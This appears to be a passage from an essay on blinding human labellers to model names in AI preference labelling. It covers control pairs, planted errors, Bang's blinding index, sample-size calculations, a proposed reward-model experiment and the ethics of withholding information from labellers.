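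Staff who answer labellers' questions need the guidelines but not the model names. Reviewers don't need the names either, and a reviewer who knows that the new model lost may look harder for a labelling mistake. But without them, staff will be slower to notice when one model has a fault, such as cutting its answers short. The code holder therefore needs a rule for when to step in, much as medical trials have a procedure for emergencies.

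The code should change from pair to pair. If the new model is always "Model 1", one careless remark can reveal it in every comparison. The EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, which advises researchers on reporting medical trials, warns about fixed codes for this reason. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) varied its code by topic and kept it from the human judges until they had submitted their rankings. It also withheld the automatic scores, which could have influenced the judges' expectations. It also matters who runs the project. In Feng's study, OpenEvidence sent out the survey and collected the ratings, even though it had a stake in the result.

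Discarding labels can change a result even if every remaining label is sound. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or "other abnormal annotator behaviors". Nothing suggests that this skewed the data, but a criterion as loose as the last one could. Suppose a new model won half of the 972 comparisons but lost 60% of the 151 that were discarded. Discarding them would raise its win rate from 50% to 52%.

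Feng and colleagues used a stricter rule, excluding any rating that took less than ten seconds. When exclusions require judgment, the person making them can work blind. Morabito and colleagues reviewed submissions for signs of automation or low effort before analysing any results, and without knowing what each participant had read about the model. *PosterHarness* (2026), which tests software that designs scientific posters, leaves out all its informal human ratings on the grounds that knowing the authors may bias a small panel without a registered plan.

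### Pairs with nothing to find

Quality can't explain a preference between two identical answers. Blind labellers who have to choose between them should pick the left-hand one about half the time. If labellers can see names, any preference for one name measures the influence of that name alone. When Qiu and colleagues asked people how similar pairs of texts were, they included pairs of identical answers and repeated pairs in reverse order.

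Labellers will soon notice exact copies, so two different answers from the same model make a subtler control. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) shows why controls of this kind need a baseline. It tested whether language models judge a military action differently when the two countries involved swap places. Rewording the first sentence of the prompt also changed the answers substantially, and swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that baseline on a 15-point bias scale. Without the baseline, the study would have attributed the models' ordinary inconsistency to the swap.

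People are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. For slight preferences, they did so in 17 out of 29. If labellers contradict themselves on a third of pairs after the order changes, the new order may not be the cause, so a developer also needs to repeat some pairs in the original order for comparison.

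*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with this inconsistency by testing its models only on strong preferences. This makes the accuracy test more reliable but removes the close pairs, where a cue has most influence. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating items, rewording them and randomising their order, partly to catch people who settle for the first acceptable answer.

Planted errors come closest to giving a preference test a known right answer. A developer takes a sound answer, adds a mistake such as a wrong drug dose, and pairs the two versions. The edit should leave length and tone unchanged, or labellers may spot it by its style. These trials measure a whole team better than individuals. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, a guesser passes about 2% of the time, but a good labeller who catches 80% of errors still fails about one time in five.

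### Testing whether the blinding held

After labellers finish a batch, the developer can ask them which answer in some of the pairs came from the newer model. Asking before they choose would make them think about it. Medical researchers often summarise such guesses with Bang's blinding index:

Blinding index = share of correct guesses - share of wrong guesses

"Don't know" answers count in the total but as neither right nor wrong guesses. An index of 0 is consistent with pure guessing, +1 means everyone guessed right, and -1 means everyone guessed wrong.

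In an invented example, labellers guess on 400 pairs and are right on 160, wrong on 100 and unsure on 140. The index is 0.40 - 0.25 = 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.23 if the guesses are independent.

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list two informal limits for successful blinding, 0.2 and a looser 0.3. The invented project would pass, but the interval includes values above the stricter limit. The limits also don't measure bias, which depends on how much a name sways labellers. Assuming labellers trust their guesses as much as a printed name, an index of 0.15 would raise the newer model's win rate by about 1 point if a favourable name adds 7 points, and by 2.4 points if it adds 16, as in Zhu's experiments.

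In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists reviewed heart measurements and guessed whether AI or a technician had made them. They were right 32.3% of the time, wrong 24.2% and unsure 43.4%, and the blinding index was below 0.09 in both groups.

People who answer "don't know" may still have a hunch. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* describes a surgical trial in which unsure patients had to guess. The index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. With only 13 patients in each group, much of this could be chance, but it takes little effort to ask for a forced guess and report the index with and without those guesses.

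If labellers rate single answers instead of pairs, the developer should calculate the index separately for each model. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real treatment guessed correctly, but 19 of the 21 who had sham treatment also thought it was real. The two groups therefore had similar expectations, although the first group's guesses alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely. Labellers who believe that every answer comes from the new model likewise have no reason to favour either model.

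Raters can also guess an answer's source correctly because the answers differ in quality. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, had three doctors compare answers by ChatGPT 3.5 and by physicians to 70 questions about medicines. The doctors were formally blind, but they identified ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time and preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long, and the doctors found factual errors in 33% to 56% of them, compared with 6% to 17% of the physicians' answers. The doctors may have marked ChatGPT down because they recognised it, but the lower quality of its answers could also explain both the recognition and the low marks.

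Suppose labellers can't recognise either model and assume the better answer came from the newer one. If the newer model gives the better answer in 60% of comparisons, they will guess right 60% of the time and wrong 40%. The index will be 0.20 even though the blinding worked perfectly. For a similar reason, CONSORT 2025, the main checklist for reporting medical trials, does not require a test of blinding.

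Pairs in which a labeller preferred the older model's answer can help separate the two explanations. A labeller who guesses from quality alone will get all of these wrong, so a high score on them suggests that the labeller recognises the models in some other way. A developer can also ask labellers why they made each guess, as *Dual-Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* did. But Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggests that developers shouldn't rely heavily on the reasons labellers give.

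### How many judgments it takes

To measure the effect of names, a developer can compare the newer model's win rates in two groups of labellers, p₁ and p₂. The number of judgments needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₂ - p₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a shift from 47.5% to 52.5% takes about 1,570 judgments per group. Detecting the 13.7-point shift that Haverals and Martin found takes only about 200.

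That larger shift was between true and swapped labels. Detecting the 7.5-point gap between true labels and no labels would take about 690 judgments per group, so adding a group with swapped labels makes an effect much easier to detect.

These figures assume that judgments are independent, but a labeller who likes new models may favour them repeatedly. The correction is the same as for labellers who work in groups, which multiplies n by 1 + (m - 1)ρ, except that m is now the number of pairs each labeller judges and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. The table applies it to the 5-point shift, assuming ρ = 0.05.

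| Pairs per labeller | Judgments per group | Labellers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 2,280 | 228 |
| 50 | 5,420 | 108 |
| 200 | 17,190 | 86 |

With this correlation, each group needs at least 79 people, however many pairs they judge. OpenAI's team of about 40 labellers for InstructGPT would have been too small to split in two. A study with a small team could instead show each labeller true names on half the pairs and swapped names on the rest, then compare that labeller's choices between the two halves.

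Finding no difference would not prove that names are harmless, because even with 1,570 independent judgments per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 percentage points either side of the result.

### The missing experiment

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, doctors rated chatbot answers both blind and unblinded, but nobody seems to have extended such a comparison to a reward model trained on the ratings. To do so, a developer could have an old model and a new one answer the same prompts, then randomly assign raters to groups that see the pairs of answers with the models' true names, swapped names or no names. All raters would get the same guidelines, pay and answers, and the coordinators would not know which group they were helping.

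The developer would then train a separate reward model on each group's labels, using the same settings. They would need to repeat each training run several times, because chance differences between runs could otherwise look like an effect of the names. If true names raise the new model's win rate from 50% to 55%, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the new model's answers will score about 0.2 points higher than with blind labels.

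The reward models also need a test that doesn't depend on any of the labels. Testing them on fresh blind labels would favour the model trained on blind labels. Fairer tests would use planted errors, maths and coding problems with known answers, and verdicts from experts who have time to look things up. To test for a learned preference for style, the developer could rewrite some of the new model's answers in the old model's style, check that the content is unchanged and compare the scores of the two versions.

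The result could favour unblinded labelling. If the labels from informed labellers produce the more accurate reward model, the names gave labellers useful information. If the reward models do equally well on known answers but score style differently, the names affected labellers' taste but not their detection of errors.

The labels would cost little by the standards of a frontier developer. Two groups of 108 people judging 50 pairs each would produce about 10,800 labels, which would cost roughly $11,000 to $108,000 at one to ten dollars a label. Training good reward models might take more labels, but a developer could run the experiment as part of a project it was already paying for.

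### Context, live feedback and secrecy

One objection to blinding is that labellers need context. A developer can describe what an agent can do without naming versions, but citations are harder because they are useful evidence and also reveal the source. Feng's solution of showing citations to a random share of raters would also work for other revealing details, such as a tool's layout.

Developers can't fully blind ordinary users, but they can assign them to unannounced versions at random and compare ratings only between people who saw the same product name. They could also ask users a short question about what they expect, as Morabito and colleagues suggest, and adjust the ratings for the answers. Adjusting for expectations is weaker than blinding because people with high expectations may differ in other ways. They may also write different prompts, and adjusting the ratings afterwards would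 not undo that.

*Blinding in Clinical Trials* lists effort, expense, harder recruitment and conditions that can differ from ordinary practice among the drawbacks of blinding. Secrecy can also be unfair to workers. Labellers who discover hidden tests may feel that their employer is trying to catch them out, especially if they can lose their jobs over one bad score. Patients in the surgical trial accepted the need for blinding, but they had volunteered for research, while a labeller may need the income.

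A developer using a blind protocol can still tell labellers what the pay is, how it will use the labels and whether the material may be distressing. It can also tell them in advance that some pairs are checks and that it will withhold some details until the project ends. Whether to disclose the employer's name is a harder decision. When a rival's model is in the comparison, labellers who know the name also know whose model they might be expected to favour, but they have a reasonable interest in knowing whom they work for.

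Swapping model names deceives people, which goes further than withholding information. Morabito's team misdescribed models to two-thirds of its participants, but it had approval from an ethics board and explained the deception afterwards. A company that tries this on paid labellers should take both precautions and limit the deception to a short experiment. For routine labelling, leaving the names out protects the data without deceiving anyone.
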